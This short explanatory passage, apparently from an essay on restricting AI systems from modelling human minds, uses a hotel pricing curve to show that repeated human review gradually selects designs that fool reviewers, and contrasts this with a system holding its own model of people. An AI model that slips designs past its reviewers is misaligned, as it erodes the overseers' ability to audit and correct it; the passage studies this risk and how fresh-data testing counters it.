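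Human refitting also brings back part of the audit problem. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that when people reject flawed designs and try again, they gradually select for designs that fool them, though they think this pressure is weaker than the pressure from a system with its own model of people. If each bad curve has a 5 per cent chance of passing review by luck, a team that tries 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of approving at least one. Testing the chosen curve on new sales data would catch many of these mistakes.

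The restriction doesn't control how the people who refit the curve use their own detailed models of minds. An engineer who works out that guests book after midnight because the last train was cancelled can add train cancellations to the hotel's curve, and the program will then raise prices whenever the last train doesn't run.
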